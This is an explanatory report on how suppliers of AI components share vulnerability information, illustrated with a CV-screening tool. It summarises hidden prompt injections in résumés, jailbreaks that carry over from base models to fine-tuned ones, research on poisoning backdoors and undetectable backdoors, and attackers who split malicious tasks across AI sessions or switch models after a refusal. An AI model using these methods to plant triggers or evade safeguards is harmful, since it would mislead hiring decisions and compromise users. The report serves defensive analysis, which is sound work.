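# Sharing sensitive information about weaknesses in AI components

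## What is shared, who holds it, and why it is sensitive

Companies rarely build an AI product entirely by themselves. They license a model from one organisation, buy data from another, download free code libraries, rent computers from a cloud company, and write the rest of the software themselves. Each of these parts is a *component*, and the organisation that makes or maintains it is its *supplier*. Suppliers learn how their components fail from their own tests, from outside researchers and from other customers' accidents. The company that sells the finished product needs much of this knowledge to make the product safe, but an attacker could use the same knowledge against it.

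### A screening tool and its suppliers

Suppose a software firm sells employers a tool that reads job applications. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool. It extracts the text of each CV, converts the text to numerical form, scores the result against the job description and ranks the candidates. A recruiter then makes the decision. The tool in the paper uses another company's model unchanged, but the firm in this example has fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on hiring records, some of which it bought. The firm runs the model on a cloud company's machines with vLLM, an open-source library for serving language models.

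Under the EU's AI Act, the firm is the *downstream provider*, which means it builds a model into its own system and is responsible for that system, whoever made the model. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. An amendment has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", but the market is already divided between firms that make models and firms that build them into systems.

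Knowledge about the system is divided among several parties. The model's developer has test results the firm has never seen, advance notice of updates, and perhaps complaints from other customers who use the same model. The data vendor knows which applicants it has little data on. The vLLM maintainers learn of security holes before the public does. Under the process in vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, researchers report privately, a small team works out a fix with the maintainers, and the public advisory comes out with the new release. The cloud host may keep logs the firm cannot access. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that the firm may have a contract with the cloud host but none with the model's developer, who may not know that the model is ranking job applicants.

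Outside researchers also hold sensitive information about weaknesses in AI components. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI problems and found that recipients rarely pass a report on to others it concerns. A researcher whose finding affects several models has to notify each developer separately.

The firm knows things that its suppliers do not. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1% of 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting company hireEZ carried hidden text meant to sway the software. General-purpose detectors did poorly on these CVs because a CV contains far more ordinary text than planted text. The maker of such a detector would have trouble learning this except from a company that screens CVs.

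The law narrows these gaps only a little. According to Punzi and colleagues, a model developer must give downstream providers only part of the documentation it must prepare for regulators. The full set, which includes the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, goes only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The vLLM maintainers owe the firm even less, because the Act exempts free and open-source suppliers from the duty to agree terms with providers of high-risk systems, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

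The harm a failure causes depends on which component fails. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments with self-promotional text that added no qualifications. The text reliably helped applicants when candidates were similar and few of them used it. Among candidates of mixed quality it worked less well on average, but it occasionally moved a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one, who would have no way of knowing. A compromised library can do wider damage. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reported that hackers had planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

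### Terms

A *weakness* is any property of a component that can make it fail or let someone misuse it. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" in much the same broad sense, which includes problems that involve no malice and have not yet harmed anyone. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an adversary can exploit. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, says they can result from design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as well as from defects. This broad view suits AI, where vulnerabilities often do not come from an error in the code. The terms are not settled, though. Longpre and colleagues give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, but say that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second.

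An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, even if only to prove it exists. For a language model, an exploit can be a paragraph of ordinary prose. A *jailbreak* is an input technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and it is universal if it works across many kinds of harmful request. A *prompt injection*, such as the hidden text in CVs, is text that someone plants in the material a model is processing, in order to change what the model does with it.

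In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists jailbreaks as examples of vulnerabilities and weaknesses. Strictly, a jailbreak is closer to an exploit. The vulnerability is whatever in the model lets the jailbreak work, and the developer may be unable to say what that is. A person who reports a jailbreak therefore usually hands over the exploit in the same message.

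*Robustness* is how well a component keeps working under errors, unusual inputs or inputs chosen to make it fail. Article 15 of the AI Act requires both robustness and cybersecurity, which Schnurr separates by cause. He takes robustness to concern errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and cybersecurity to concern outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change what the system does. A badly scanned CV would then be a robustness problem, and a CV with hidden text would be a cybersecurity problem.

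Security findings are hard to separate from robustness findings. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) applies "robustness" to a system's ability to keep operating as intended while people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) calls the Act's definition insufficiently specified. The same property can also belong to both categories. More than nine in ten of the hidden passages that Zhang and colleagues found contained no instruction to the model, only extra professional content such as lists of skills. If the developer's tests show that the model gives such lists too much weight, a quality report that records this as a limit on accuracy would also show a dishonest applicant what to add to an application. A supplier that keeps its security findings confidential but publishes its robustness findings may therefore reveal the information it meant to protect.

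A *patch* removes a weakness, while a *mitigation* leaves it in place but makes it harder to exploit. Suppliers do not always say which one they have issued. GitLab's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026), an entry in a public database of advisories, concerns a vulnerability that lets an attacker disable a service. The earlier fix had only switched the affected feature off by default, so a firm that read "fixed" and switched the feature on would still have been vulnerable.

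An *embargo* is the period in which the recipients of a report keep it confidential, usually so that a fix is ready when the weakness becomes public. The vLLM project gives certain organisations advance notice on these terms. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced the arrangement, which was then open only to distributors of open-source operating systems. Under the policy as of April 2026, any organisation that ships or uses the library, including the screening firm, could apply, and the project decided case by case. It typically sent its private emails a few days before a release.

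CERT/CC warns that embargoed information is more likely to leak with every added party and every added week. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies also warn that adding parties makes a leak more likely, in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They add that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the vulnerability themselves. An independent second finding like this is called a *rediscovery*.

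### From test scope to working exploit

Suppliers who say they "shared a vulnerability" can mean very different things. CERT/CC observes that some reports only warn of a general problem in a product, while others include code that attacks it. Schnurr lists mostly less sensitive information that suppliers might give high-risk providers under Article 15: the scope of testing, triggers of poor performance, possible vulnerabilities, safeguards and patches. The table below lists types of information from least to most sensitive, with invented examples for the screening tool.

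| Information | Example for the screening tool | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of testing | The developer tested the model on typed CVs but not on scans | A hint about where nobody has looked |
| Known failure conditions | Scores become unreliable on very long applications | A condition to aim for |
| Affected versions | Two releases of the serving library, with one optional feature on | A list of targets |
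| Mitigations | Switch the feature off; compare the extracted text with the visible page | A pointer to the faulty part |
| Reproducing inputs | The CV that produced the wrong ranking | A pattern to copy and vary |
| Working exploits | A program that makes such CVs for any vacancy | The attack itself |

This order of sensitivity is approximate. If a flaw is simple, a skilled attacker may need only the general warning, and an exploit loses most of its value once every user has installed the patch. More sensitive information is also not always more useful to defenders. Red Hat, which ships vLLM in its own products, published a bulletin, *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features*, about a vulnerability in one experimental option for running a model across several machines. Red Hat told customers that its products do not enable such multi-machine setups by default and that no other configurations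 were affected. Customers could use this to check their own settings without learning how the attack works.

Whoever repairs the component needs more information than the screening firm. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need the model's name and version, the channel the user accessed it through and the user's location, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Developers will usually also want the input that reproduces the flaw, which the screening firm can often do without.

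### The tension

According to Schnurr, information from suppliers about the robustness and cybersecurity of their components can help a firm find and mitigate vulnerabilities that its tests of the finished system might miss. The same information is particularly sensitive because malicious actors could exploit it. Since vulnerabilities and remedies may emerge after the product is in use, Schnurr says suppliers should pass the information on in time and through agreed channels.

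CISA and its partners advise companies to keep vulnerability reports out of their ordinary customer-support channels, where staff may overlook a report or disclose it by accident. Timing also matters, because even an accurate warning mainly helps investigators if it arrives after the attack.

Schnurr would match the channel to the sensitivity of the information. General facts would go in public documents, details such as performance figures would pass confidentially between supplier and customer, and the most sensitive material, in which he includes "security-relevant vulnerabilities", would go to a regulator or a trusted third party. Sending vulnerabilities there fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because a regulator can check that the developer is dealing with a vulnerability but cannot change the screening firm's settings. To mitigate anything, the firm needs some version of the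 warning, perhaps one without the reproducing input. Schnurr concedes that the Act currently provides no stand-alone legal basis for sending the information to a regulator instead of the provider.

Information about weaknesses can also be commercially sensitive. Test results can reveal trade secrets or show a competitor where a product is poor, and a customer who is refused them cannot easily tell whether the supplier fears attackers or rivals. A confidentiality agreement protects a trade secret fairly well, because the supplier can sue, but it does much less about a leaked exploit, which anyone who has it can use. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have a stake in how much suppliers must disclose, are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, though the views are his own.

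### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that are often confused. *Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, generally before anything has gone wrong. It goes in several directions and depends on trust. *Incident reporting* is formally notifying an authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It generally goes one way, and the obligation usually comes from a law or an agreement. *Incident response* is containing the event and recovering from it, under time pressure and mostly by the affected company's own staff.

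The vLLM maintainers are sharing information when they warn the screening firm about a new vulnerability. If an attacker gets in before the firm acts, the response includes shutting the service down and finding out which rankings are wrong. Reporting means telling the market surveillance authority, if the event counts as a serious incident under the AI Act. Schnurr notes that the Act's article on serious incidents requires the provider of the high-risk system to report but does not require suppliers to cooperate in the investigation. The firm may therefore have to explain a failure whose cause only its supplier can see.

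The Forum gives two practical reasons for keeping the activities apart. A company will share less if joining a sharing group exposes it to reporting duties, and a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to respond. The Forum's members, who agreed in March 2025 to share such information with one another, can be expected to prefer voluntary channels because many reporting duties would fall on them, but the argument about incentives is still sound.

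The Forum's definition of sharing includes frontier developers, researchers, governments and civil society, but not companies that build products on the developers' models, such as the screening firm. A supplier's warning to such a company also runs mostly one way, and a contract may require it. CERT/CC's term *vulnerability response* fits better. It means handling vulnerabilities in products, whether or not anyone has yet exploited them.

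Anyone setting up a channel for sharing information about weaknesses in AI components first has to work out how much a supplier's information adds to a firm's own tests and how much it would help an attacker, because the decision to share at all depends on both. The next step is to see which practices carry over to AI from software security, which has long experience with disclosure, and from cybersecurity, aviation and biology, which have run closed groups for sensitive findings. The parties should then write their terms before a weakness is found and gives one of them a reason to withhold information. When one is found, somebody has to choose the recipients, judge the severity, decide how much detail each recipient gets, and set a deadline that allows for weaknesses no patch will remove. The last step is to check whether the channel works, though the parties need to decide much earlier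 what they will count.

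## What supplier information reveals that testing the finished system misses

The screening firm can test its own tool by rerunning old applications, comparing the tool's rankings with those of experienced recruiters and paying people to attack the tool. These tests can miss a failure for several reasons, and what a supplier could add depends on the reason. The failure may occur only with a very rare input. It may lie in code that a supplier copied from another project, or in the base model, if fine-tuning did not remove it. It may also appear only when two components interact, in which case both suppliers may be unaware of it.

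### The arithmetic of blind testing

Suppose the tool misranks one application in every 100,000. If the firm draws its test applications at random, each one has a probability p = 1/100,000 of showing the fault. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 10% for 10,000 tests. Now suppose the model's developer tells the firm that the faults occur in applications that mix two alphabets, and that the model gets about one in 100 of those wrong. If the firm tests 300 such applications, its chance of seeing the fault rises to about 95%.

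Suppose one in 1,000 applications mixes alphabets, and the system fails on one in a hundred of those. A random sample of 10,000 applications would contain only about ten with mixed alphabets, so it would probably miss the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the firm needs roughly 3/p tests, where p is the chance that a single test triggers the fault. With random sampling, that is about 300,000 tests. If the developer tells the firm that the fault occurs with mixed alphabets, the firm can test only those applications and needs about 300.

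| Share of test inputs that show the fault | Chance of seeing it in 300 tests | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | over 99% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99% | 300 |

If the firm runs ten thousand tests and finds no faults, it can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A tool that handles a million applications a year could still misrank up to 300 of them.

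The formula also holds only if the firm recognises the fault when it occurs. Unlike a crash, a wrong ranking can look reasonable and go unnoticed. If reviewers spot only half of the wrong rankings, the chance that the 300 targeted tests reveal the fault falls from 95% to about 78%. Reviewers can catch more of them if the supplier describes what the fault looks like as well as where it occurs.

### Planted triggers

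A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. One way to plant it is *poisoning*, which means adding doctored examples to the training data. Accidental faults turn up at some steady rate, but an attacker can choose a trigger that no ordinary applicant would write, so p is practically zero.

Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many doctored documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, designed to make a model produce gibberish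 after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

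Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. In a further experiment, the trigger switched a model's output from English to German, but phrases that resembled the trigger did not cause the switch. This makes triggers harder to find through testing, because testers who try a similar phrase get no sign that they are close.

The study is limited because gibberish is easy to measure and fairly harmless, 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor. In the experiment closest to the screening firm's situation, Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model complied with harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. Again, the number of doctored examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The researchers acknowledge that it is less clear how easily an attacker could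 get such examples into a real fine-tuning dataset.

If the firm's data vendor discovers that a contractor tampered with one batch and tells the firm which one, the firm can search a few thousand records for a possible trigger instead of everything an applicant might write.

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this using cryptography in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few digits in any application so that the classifier approves the loan.

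To plant a backdoor, a dishonest trainer runs a procedure that returns a classifier and a key. A second procedure uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

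The theorem covers fewer kinds of model when the tester can see more. If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, a trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Roughly speaking, the classifier misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to find a bad input. If the tester also has the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs cover only two simple kinds of model: those built on random Fourier features, and neural networks with a single hidden layer. These proofs assume that certain problems about lattices and about finding hidden structure in random data are hard to solve. In both cases, the trainer uses the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

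None of this shows that any real model contains such a backdoor, and the stronger result does not extend to large language models. Disclosure is also unlikely to help against a dishonest supplier, which will not report its own backdoor. But an honest supplier might be able to prove its model clean with evidence about how it was trained, which test scores cannot do. For instance, the customer could supply the random numbers used in training, and the supplier could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and that they are poorly suited to cases where the customer is paying for the supplier's expertise and has no algorithm to prescribe.

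There is more hope of detecting backdoors that enter a model only through doctored training examples, the usual route in research on language models. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if a training run can teach a model to recognise the trigger from a set of labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the run to obtain a detector. A trigger rule too complicated for the detector to learn would also have been too complicated to plant in the model through examples. Results from experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument.

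But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that do not. Kaneko expects these to come from attack exercises or the investigation of an incident. A supplier that has investigated an incident may have them, but its customers almost certainly do not. An attacker could also use these inputs.

### Code that suppliers copied

Processing a test job application uses only some of the tool's code. vLLM, the library that runs the firm's model, also contains code that lets processes on different machines exchange messages, and CVs never pass through it. An intruder could use that code to take over the server while every ranking remained correct.

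Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a flaw its researchers found in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. The software accepted messages over a network connection without checking who had sent them, then unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. Anyone who could reach the connection could therefore run programs on the server. Meta switched to a safer format in October 2024.

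The researchers then looked at other programs that serve AI models and found almost the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's developers had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

In May 2025 vLLM moved its users to a newer engine without the flaw, and NVIDIA added a check on where messages came from. Modular replaced pickle in June. Oligo published its full account in November, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) covered it. By then, SGLang had only partly fixed the problem, and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

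For seven months after Meta's fix, a firm that used vLLM would have found nothing about its own software in Meta's advisory. Scanners that compare installed packages with public lists of vulnerabilities would have missed vLLM's flaw because it was not yet listed. SGLang's users were worse off. In May 2025 a public advisory described the flaw in vLLM, and a comment in SGLang's code named vLLM as the source, but someone had to connect the two. A supplier that kept a list of the files it had copied could have made that connection and told its customers when one of the originals turned out to be vulnerable.

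Oligo Security, which sells a product that detects this kind of flaw, documents that code was copied into SGLang and Modular's server. Its evidence of copying in the other projects is mainly that the code looks similar. Oligo also reports thousands of connections of the same general type open to the internet, some clearly part of working AI services, but an open connection does not prove that the software behind it unpacks messages unsafely.

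A firm with the source code could in principle have found the flaw itself, since programmers have long known that pickle is dangerous, but the amount of code makes that hard. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects, all with documented use in real products, that together do every job in a typical AI system, from collecting data to serving answers. The projects list 4,664 direct dependencies, and following those to their own dependencies leads to 11,508 packages. The projects and packages together contain about 392 million lines of code, which would take one reviewer more than a century to read at 10,000 lines a day. Nearly four lines come from outside packages for every line in the projects themselves.

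One product would not use all 48 projects, and AI tools can read code far faster than a person. But the count leaves out indirect dependencies of the parts written in C and C++. It also covers only what package managers can trace, so it misses files that developers copied by hand, as happened in SGLang. The firm's suppliers are much better placed to know about those files than the firm is.

### Weaknesses in the base model

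Fine-tuning usually leaves much of the original (base) model's internal structure unchanged, so a jailbreak that works on the base model may well work on the screening tool too.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this with eight openly released chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned each model separately on five ordinary tasks, such as coding and school mathematics, producing 40 new models. Then they played an attacker who has a copy of the base model but cannot send questions to the fine-tuned one. They used the base model to prepare jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests and counted how many worked on both the base model and its fine-tuned version.

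With the researchers' method, the average success rate ranged from 63% to 89%, depending on the base model. An older technique, prepared on the base model in the same way, reached 9% to 40%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the attacker's skill. Techniques that did not set out to use the base model stayed at about 25% or lower, except where one happened to use it. When the researchers further trained some of the fine-tuned models on human preferences, a common way of making models safer, their method's success rate fell only slightly, from 62–83% to 54–76%.

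Inheritance does not explain all of this. When Tan and colleagues prepared the jailbreaks on a different base model, the success rate usually fell, but in many cases it stayed above 60%. Some weaknesses seem common to language models in general, and a firm could learn about those from public research without asking its supplier. The base models had at most 13 billion parameters and are several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

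The result is still useful to a defender, because the jailbreaks that the developer has already seen work on the base model make a much better first test set for the fine-tuned model than anything the firm could think up. The researchers found that the base model's internal activity alone predicted well which jailbreaks would carry over, so a developer could sort its list before sending it. The firm can do some of this work itself if the base model is public, but only the developer can examine the internal activity of a hosted model that the firm fine-tunes remotely.

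To learn which weaknesses its model shares with others, a firm may need to ask suppliers about the fine-tuning data as well as the base model. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied inputs that make a model produce extremely long answers, which can tie up a service. Inputs prepared for one Llama model worked poorly on other Llama models but well on models from other families that had been fine-tuned on the same data.

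Evidence that a base model is safe carries over to systems built on it less reliably than evidence of a weakness. Fine-tuning a model for a task can weaken its safeguards, as *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found among fine-tuned models published for reuse. Companies that reuse such models often have only partial information about how they were trained. A developer's report that its base model refused every harmful request in testing is therefore weak evidence that the screening tool will do the same. But if the developer reports that a particular jailbreak worked on the base model, the firm can try that jailbreak on the tool.

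### Components that fail only together

Suppose every component of a CV-screening tool passes its supplier's tests. The tool uses an embedding model to turn CVs and job descriptions into numbers, which it compares to score applicants. It stores the numbers for each job description. The model's supplier then releases a better version, and the tool uses it for new CVs but keeps the job description numbers from the old version. The scores are now meaningless, but the tool still produces one for every applicant and shows no error message.

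Cesarano and Monperrus call dependencies of this kind undeclared behavioural couplings. Ordinary software tends to produce an obvious error when two parts are incompatible, and package managers check version numbers to prevent such mismatches. They don't check whether a stored index still matches its embedding model, or whether a prompt still suits the format of a model's answers. The problem is worst with hosted models, because the supplier can change the model without telling anyone. Over three months in which OpenAI published no list of changes, GPT-4's score on one test of recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Customers who had tuned a product to the older behaviour could not go back to the earlier version.

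According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a malicious adapter, a small add-on file, can change a model's behaviour without changing its base weights. A firm that checked only the base weights against the developer's published fingerprint would find nothing wrong.

In the embedding example, the firm deals with both components directly, so it could work out what had happened. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, describe interactions that are harder to see. They draw the supply chain as a network, with an arrow from each component to whatever someone built from it. A company normally knows the components it uses directly, and sometimes the ones behind those. If it can see m steps back, it can't see interactions between components further back than that.

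The screening firm could easily have such a problem. Suppose the vendor of its hiring records collected some of the CVs from public websites that the model's developer had also used for the original training. The model has then trained on some of these CVs twice, and may be overconfident about applicants who resemble them. If the firm also holds back part of the vendor's data for testing, its results will look better than they should, and more tests on the same data will not correct them.

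The vendor knows where it got the CVs and the developer knows which websites it used, but neither has any reason to compare. Hopkins and colleagues add that nobody can recover any overlap between the two sets of sources from the finished model, because training blends them together. The firm has to ask both suppliers for their sources and compare them itself, since one supplier's answer wouldn't reveal the overlap.

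### Could the firm simply test harder?

If a test costs one cent, 300,000 tests cost $3,000, which may well be cheaper than negotiating with a supplier's lawyers. Judging the results is more expensive. Software can flag a crash or a missing score, but somebody has to know the right ranking to recognise a wrong one, and nobody will check 300,000 rankings by hand. A second model could check them, but it may make the same mistakes if it comes from the same base model.

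Good testers follow up odd answers rather than drawing inputs at random, so the table above is too pessimistic about many weaknesses. It is far too optimistic about a backdoor with an exact trigger, which gives testers no odd answers to follow up. More intensive testing through the system's normal interface also doesn't help with a flaw like ShadowMQ, which requires inspecting the code and the network.

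Skilled testers seem to benefit from inside information too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave the government testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed rules on prohibited content. It also gave them versions of its models without safeguards and the scores from the software that detects jailbreaks. The testers found several vulnerabilities, including a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign part of its defences. Anthropic says the documents helped them choose promising areas instead of "searching blindly". The UK AI Security Institute said that its evaluations of both Anthropic and OpenAI had benefited from non-public details.

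This is testimony from the parties, who had reasons to speak well of the arrangement. Nobody compared these testers with equally skilled ones who lacked the documents, so nobody knows how much the documents contributed compared with the unprotected models or the year of practice. The arrangement also depends on the supplier's goodwill. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026 that the institute had not received Anthropic's newest model before its release, when the company could still have changed the safeguards before anyone used them.

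### What suppliers cannot foresee

Suppliers may also know too little about their customers' products to be worth asking, as the poor performance of general-purpose detectors on real CVs suggests. Schnurr would have suppliers volunteer what a customer would not know to ask about, and customers ask about anything specific to their own use.

Most of the information in the cases above required no foresight from suppliers. SGLang's developers did not have to foresee a recruitment tool to say that they had copied a file from vLLM. A data vendor can name its sources, and a model developer can list the jailbreaks that have worked, without knowing who will use the information or what for. The customer can judge what the information means for the product.

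A supplier's list will still be incomplete, and a firm that tested only what was on it would be worse off than before. But a firm can test what is on the list and still use most of its tests to look for other faults. If it can run 10,000 tests and uses 300 of them on the class of inputs that the supplier named, the remaining 9,700 give it a 9.2% chance of finding some other fault that appears once in 100,000 tests, down from 9.5%.

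Customers sometimes discover a problem in a component before its supplier does. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how attackers got malicious releases of Ultralytics, a widely used package of vision models, into public distribution. The releases secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Developers noticed something wrong with the package, and several projects built on it reported mining on their own systems. They used public discussion threads to work out what had happened and how to limit the damage. No supplier had foreseen the attack, which came to light through information from the package's users.

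Finally, a warning helps only if the people who need it act on it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. Developers had used 3,757 of them in more than 5,000 open-source projects, and had fine-tuned some into 419 further models. One flagged sentiment-classification model appeared in 449 projects and 82 public applications. The flags came from automated scanners, so they don't prove that the models were malicious, and a model's appearance in a project's code doesn't show that anyone was harmed. But among the recurring ways developers used these models, Nguyen and colleagues found no code that checked where a model had come from or made it safe to load. All of these developers had access to the database, but they had to look up the models themselves.

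## How the same information helps attackers, and when sharing is still worth it

Attackers can search a public database of unsafe models as easily as developers can. A private warning is harder for them to get, but a recipient may leak it, or an outsider may work out the weakness from the repairs that follow. Whether to share information about a weakness depends on how much work it would save an attacker, how soon an attacker would have found the weakness anyway, and how many users can protect themselves before attackers use it.

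### What a disclosure saves an attacker

A hint about where to look is as useful to an attacker as to a tester. The developer's tip about mixed alphabets, which cut the screening firm's testing a thousandfold, would cut an attacker's search by as much. The attacker could also stop at the first success, while the firm would have to keep looking for other faults.

Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, cites an experiment that measured how much hints about a vulnerability help an attacker. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) asked an agent built on GPT-4 to exploit fifteen known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited thirteen (87%) when given their official descriptions and one (7%) without them. The sample is small and GPT-4 is long out of date. Newer models find serious flaws without a description, so a description probably adds less to an attacker's chances than it did in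 2024, though it still saves time.

A patch reveals more than a description does, because anyone can compare the old and new code to see which lines changed. Working out the flaw from those changes used to take a specialist. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) describes how people now use AI agents to search a project's recent changes for a likely security fix, identify the flaw it fixes, and write a working exploit. Silcock, a programmer who says he is no security expert, suggests assuming that an exploit is in circulation as soon as a project announces a security patch. That is much faster than earlier practice. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found that skilled developers took a median of 22 days to write an exploit for a vulnerability they had already found.

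The developer of a hosted model reveals less when it fixes a weakness, because it publishes no code. Outsiders can only compare the model's answers before and after the fix.

Third, attackers save work by reusing exploits, since an exploit for one component may work on every product that contains it. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a newsletter of the investment firm a16z, Ezra and Zhang (2026) relay an account by the security company GreyNoise of a campaign against a print-management server. On the last day of August 2026, one person set a few hundred AI agents to work on two vulnerabilities that had become public four days earlier. The agents wrote the exploits and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into eleven organisations in 26 seconds, and the total reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools.

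Few attackers would study the screening firm's tool for its own sake. But other organizations use the same model, and a jailbreak written for a bank's chatbot may also work on the screening tool, as Tan and colleagues' results on fine-tuned models suggest.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that hosts its own model can respond to a reported jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a filter, and every customer gets the change at once. It can also look for people who try the jailbreak and close their accounts. If the developer has released the model's weights, it loses these options for the downloaded copies. It can publish a better version, but it cannot delete the old one from other people's computers, and a customer who fine-tuned the old version has to repeat that work on the new one.

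An attacker can also practise on a downloaded copy. Nobody limits the number of attempts or sees them, and the attacker can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Information about a weakness in downloadable weights therefore stays useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs a product built on those weights. The weakness is also harder to keep secret, since anyone with a copy can look for it.

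Attackers also use downloadable models as tools. The agents in the print-server campaign ran on a cheap one. When Madhavapeddy wanted to examine a flaw in his own software, Anthropic's Claude Fable refused on security grounds, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did the work. Refusals by hosted models don't stop every attacker. Some split a malicious task across several AI sessions so that no single session looks suspicious (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

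### How quickly attacks follow

Three security companies published measurements in 2026, and at first sight they contradict each other.

| Source | Which vulnerabilities | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Exploited ones, 2025 | Release of the patch to exploitation | Mean of about −7 days |
| VulnCheck | 495 of any age that joined its list of exploited vulnerabilities, January to June 2026 | Publication to first evidence of exploitation | Median of 80 days |
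| Rapid7 | 43 newly exploited ones of high or critical severity, July to September 2026 | Public disclosure to exploitation | Average of 3 days; 71% within a week |

The negative figure comes from Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant. It means that attackers often struck before a patch existed. Madhavapeddy puts the same measure at about 63 days in 2018 and 2019. The measure is a mean, so a few vulnerabilities that attackers had used quietly for months can pull it well below zero. Rapid7's figures, which Pogorelec reports, cover only serious vulnerabilities that were newly exploited in the quarter. VulnCheck's list also includes old vulnerabilities that attackers have only recently started exploiting.

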